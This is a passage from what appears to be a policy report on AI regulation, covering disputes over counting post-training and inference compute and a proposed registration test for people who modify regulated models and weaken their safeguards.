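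*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether to count the compute used for post-training and for running the model. Counting it would track ability better, but a developer can't know before release how much compute future users will use for each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to settle such questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

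For people who modify someone else's model, Williams and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't depend on compute alone. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated. Modifiers would meet the test if they knowingly weakened the safeguards in a significant way, or had another reason to think their change had made the model unacceptably dangerous. Warning signs would include heavy use of compute and a large gain on tasks relevant to dangerous fields. Modifiers who met the test would have to register and then show that the model was still safe or that new safeguards had dealt with the risk.

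This fits the evidence better than the EU's one-third rule, because a fine-tune that removes refusals could qualify even if it cost only a few dollars, while most medical and legal fine-tunes would not. Williams and colleagues also suggest an exemption where the original developer has shown that the model is safe even without its safeguards, which would reward thorough testing before release.

They recommend waiting to see whether modified models cause enough harm to justify such a rule, and they accept that modifiers would have to make difficult judgments about risk. The rule would mainly reach well-meaning companies, like the biology start-up in METR's example, because criminals wouldn't register.
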